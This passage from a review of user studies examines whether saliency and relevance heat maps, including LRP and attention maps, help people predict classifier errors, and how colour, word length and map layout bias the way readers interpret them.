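The network correctly detected the animal in six of the 14 photographs, missed it in four, and detected an animal that wasn't there in the other four. Someone who always answered that the network would detect an animal would have been right for 10 of the 14, or 71 per cent, and would have scored higher than the average participant who had maps. Participants didn't know these proportions. They expected the network to be right in 67 per cent of cases, but it was right in only 43 per cent.

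The maps seem to have helped most where the network missed an animal. Participants with maps predicted 44 per cent of these misses. Those without maps predicted about 30 per cent, judging by the paper's averages, and this difference would account for roughly three quarters of the overall gain. But Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about particular kinds of error, because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photographs in which the network correctly detected nothing.

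The maps had a much stronger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Features that a map could highlight, such as legs, ears and outlines, made up 84 per cent of those listed by people with maps and 55 per cent for people without. People with maps mentioned colour and background less often. That is an improvement if the network relies on legs and outlines. But a map cannot highlight brightness or contrast, which are properties of the whole picture, so it may lead people to overlook them.

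### Sensible maps of wrong answers

Readers tend to expect a right answer when the map looks sensible. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) studied this with a transformer that answers questions about photographs. They averaged the attention weights of all heads in its last layer and displayed the result on the photograph. People predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and were right 57.18 per cent of the time without maps and 56.87 per cent with them.

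To find out why the maps didn't help, Ray and colleagues compared them with records of where people look when they answer the same questions. The better a set of maps matched these records, the more often participants expected a right answer. Looking in the right place is a reasonable sign of competence in a person, but the match was almost the same for the model's right answers (a rank correlation of 0.32) as for its wrong ones (0.31). In one example, the model attended to a dump truck but called it a "pickup".

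Ray and colleagues then trained a second network to predict when the first would fail, and highlighted the regions that led to that prediction. They report that adding these "error maps" to improved attention maps raised people's accuracy by about 30 per cent. They aimed to be helpful rather than faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, a display can improve people's decisions without showing how the model reached its answer.

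Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, also found no benefit from heat maps. They call all heat maps "attention", but their network was convolutional and had no attention heads. They divided 180 people into nine groups. Five groups each saw one kind of heat map (LRP was among them), three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation. Participants then judged which bird photographs the network would classify correctly.

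None of the heat maps significantly improved these judgements or helped people tell a more reliable network from a less reliable one. Two other kinds of explanation did improve the judgements: those showing how much a concept, such as stripes, mattered to the network, and those showing what change to the picture would have led to a different label. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the usefulness of LRP maps at 1.6 and that of the concept explanations at 7.4.

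This result is compatible with the small gain that Alqaraawi and colleagues found. Their difference of 5.6 percentage points was barely significant with 32 people in each group, so a study with groups of about 20, like Akula and Zhu's, could easily miss an effect of that size.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) says there is only thin evidence that heat maps reveal a classifier's errors. It cites a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. It also notes that few studies compare the map with the model's own confidence. If people can already spot likely errors from low probabilities, a map is useful only when it helps them do better.

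### How people read coloured words

Text maps might seem easier to read, because each word has its own colour. Schuff gave the words of 150 short reviews random shades of red and asked 50 crowdworkers how important one word in each review had been "to the model", from 1 to 7. The shade had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but other things mattered too:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to a length of about eight letters, probably because they have a larger coloured area.
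- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what mattered.
- Ratings rose in the course of the session.

The participants' comments suggest the same. One gave a red full stop a rating of only 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important. Another wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice" a very pale word. Dismissing pale areas like this would be a serious mistake on a relevance map, because many pale patches can together supply most of the score, as the water around the boat did in the earlier example.

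The effect of word length appeared again in a German study and in one that used attribution scores from a real model. When Schuff replaced the colours with a bar for each word, the effect disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained. Correcting the colours in advance stopped the ratings from drifting upwards but introduced a different bias related to word length.

The colours of neighbouring words also influence readers. Jacovi and colleagues showed people Wikipedia sentences and asked, for example, how important "York" was in "New York". With random colours, a strongly coloured word could make the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, and less important if they were unrelated. When the colours showed scores from a real model, the word on the right in a phrase influenced how people rated the word on the left. These effects were smaller than the effect of a word's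 own colour, but a designer who wanted to correct for them would not know which direction to adjust the colours.

Transformer maps may be more prone to this problem because they often colour pieces of a single word separately. They also use two colours, whereas both of these studies used one colour and varied only its strength.

When Zhao and colleagues asked people whether an image map matched an object, they were more willing to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little. People may therefore reject a faithful map that covers only part of an object, such as the bird's beak in the earlier example.

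### Misreadings that the method invites

Some mistakes would remain even if everyone perceived the colours perfectly, because people want to know things that relevance does not tell them. One such mistake, as with "awful" and "dreadful" earlier, is to take a word's share of the score for the effect of removing it. Suppose a model gives a review a score of 4 for "negative" because of two words that play identical roles. If the shares must add up to 4, each word gets 2. At least three different models fit this map:

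| Model | Both words | One word removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 for each word | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adds 4 only if both words are present | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 4 if at least one word is present | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A reader who mistakes each word's share of the relevance for its own effect on the score will assume the first model. In the second, the words might be "not" and "good", which count as negative only together. The map cannot show this because the conservation rule splits their joint effect into a separate amount for each word. Alqaraawi and colleagues raise the same problem for image maps, from which people cannot tell how far the score would fall without a given feature or whether two features interact.

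Readers can also misinterpret blue, which marks evidence against the answer on an LRP map but regions that hardly matter on some other heat maps. Schoop, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis*, used a network to predict whether people would think they could tap a given part of an app's screen. Their heat maps, made with a method called XRAI, show the most influential regions in red and the least influential in blue. Someone used to these maps could easily mistake a blue word on an LRP map for one that hardly affected the answer.

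For example, a model that adds up a score for each word might give "long but gripping" a total of 3 for "positive", with 5 from "gripping", −2 from "long" and 0 from "but". Removing "long" would raise the total to 5, but a reader who thinks blue means "ignored" will expect it to stay at 3.

Uncoloured areas can mislead too. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, the LRP map usually highlighted very little when the network missed an animal. People wanted to know what the network had missed, but a map can only divide up the evidence the network found.

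### Showing what happens when parts are missing

A display could distinguish the three models in the table by showing the scores after parts of the input are removed. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues did this for a convolutional network. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that alone gave the network at least 90 per cent of its original confidence. Ten patches or fewer were enough for about 80 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Li adds that more than 30 per cent of the photographs have several such sets, so a single heat map may highlight one region when another would have been enough by itself.

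Their display, a structured attention graph, starts with a few of these sets. Each branch removes one more patch and shows the network's new confidence. (Here too, "attention" refers to heat maps in general.)

In the experiment, 60 students saw two versions of a photograph with different parts covered, and chose the one for which the network would be more confident in its original label. They answered first without an explanation and then with one. Students given graphs as explanations got 8.6 of 10 questions right, compared with 5.4 for those given I-GOS heat maps and 5.3 for those given Grad-CAM heat maps. According to Li, the graphs raised accuracy from 57 to 86 per cent, while both kinds of heat map lowered it slightly.

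People who used the graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, whereas people who used heat maps were about equally confident in both cases. The graphs took about 70 per cent longer to use. They also needed a good interface. An earlier version without highlighted links between the question and the graph reached only 66 per cent.

Part of this success comes from the choice of question. The graph lists the network's confidence for partly covered versions of a photograph, and participants were asked about two other partly covered versions of the same photograph, so they had data close to the answer. Li also says the task involves images with multiple explanations, for which a single heat map is least adequate. Unlike the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, the experiment did not test whether people could predict the network's behaviour on new photographs.

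### Where maps have helped

Maps have helped people learn a difficult visual task. Li describes a method that condenses a bird classifier's internal signals into a few concepts and displays each as a heat map. With these maps, people's accuracy at telling similar kinds of gull apart rose from 56 to 72 per cent. The maps brought no gain on images of breast cancer cells, which people soon learned to classify almost as well as the network. Both experiments measured how well people classified images, not how well they understood the classifier.

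In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts working with a model were 81.7 per cent accurate when they had heat maps as well as concept explanations, and 75 per cent accurate with concept explanations alone. The sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09).

The most convincing successes involve an obvious flaw. Li reports that heat maps of a COVID-19 classifier sometimes highlighted printed characters in the corner of an X-ray, which made the researchers suspect that the classifier was relying on them. A separate test confirmed this. When the researchers gave the classifier an image that contained only the characters and a blurred chest, it still predicted COVID-19. Removing the characters from the data made classifiers work much better on new images.

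Alqaraawi and colleagues recount a similar case from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People rightly trusted it less after seeing the explanations. But one suspicious region was enough to reveal the flaw in each of these classifiers, and most errors are less obvious.

Apparently no one has published an experiment in which people see LRP maps of a transformer and then try to predict its behaviour. Alqaraawi and colleagues used LRP on a convolutional network, and Ray and colleagues used a transformer but showed its raw attention. Tan and colleagues applied AttnLRP to language models, but the two people who judged the maps belonged to the research team. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which object a heat map pointed to. This tests whether a map singles out one object, but someone can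 name the object without knowing what the model would do if the object were removed.

An experiment with LRP maps could also separate errors in reading a map from errors caused by an unfaithful map, which Labarta and colleagues could not do. Participants would predict whether the model's score rises, falls or stays the same when a word is deleted. In a model that adds up one number per word, relevance equals the effect of deletion, so every wrong prediction is a reading error. Asking the same questions about a transformer would show how much accuracy people lose when the map is only approximately right. A group shown maps with randomly shuffled colours would show whether people use the colours or rely on their own sense of which words matter.
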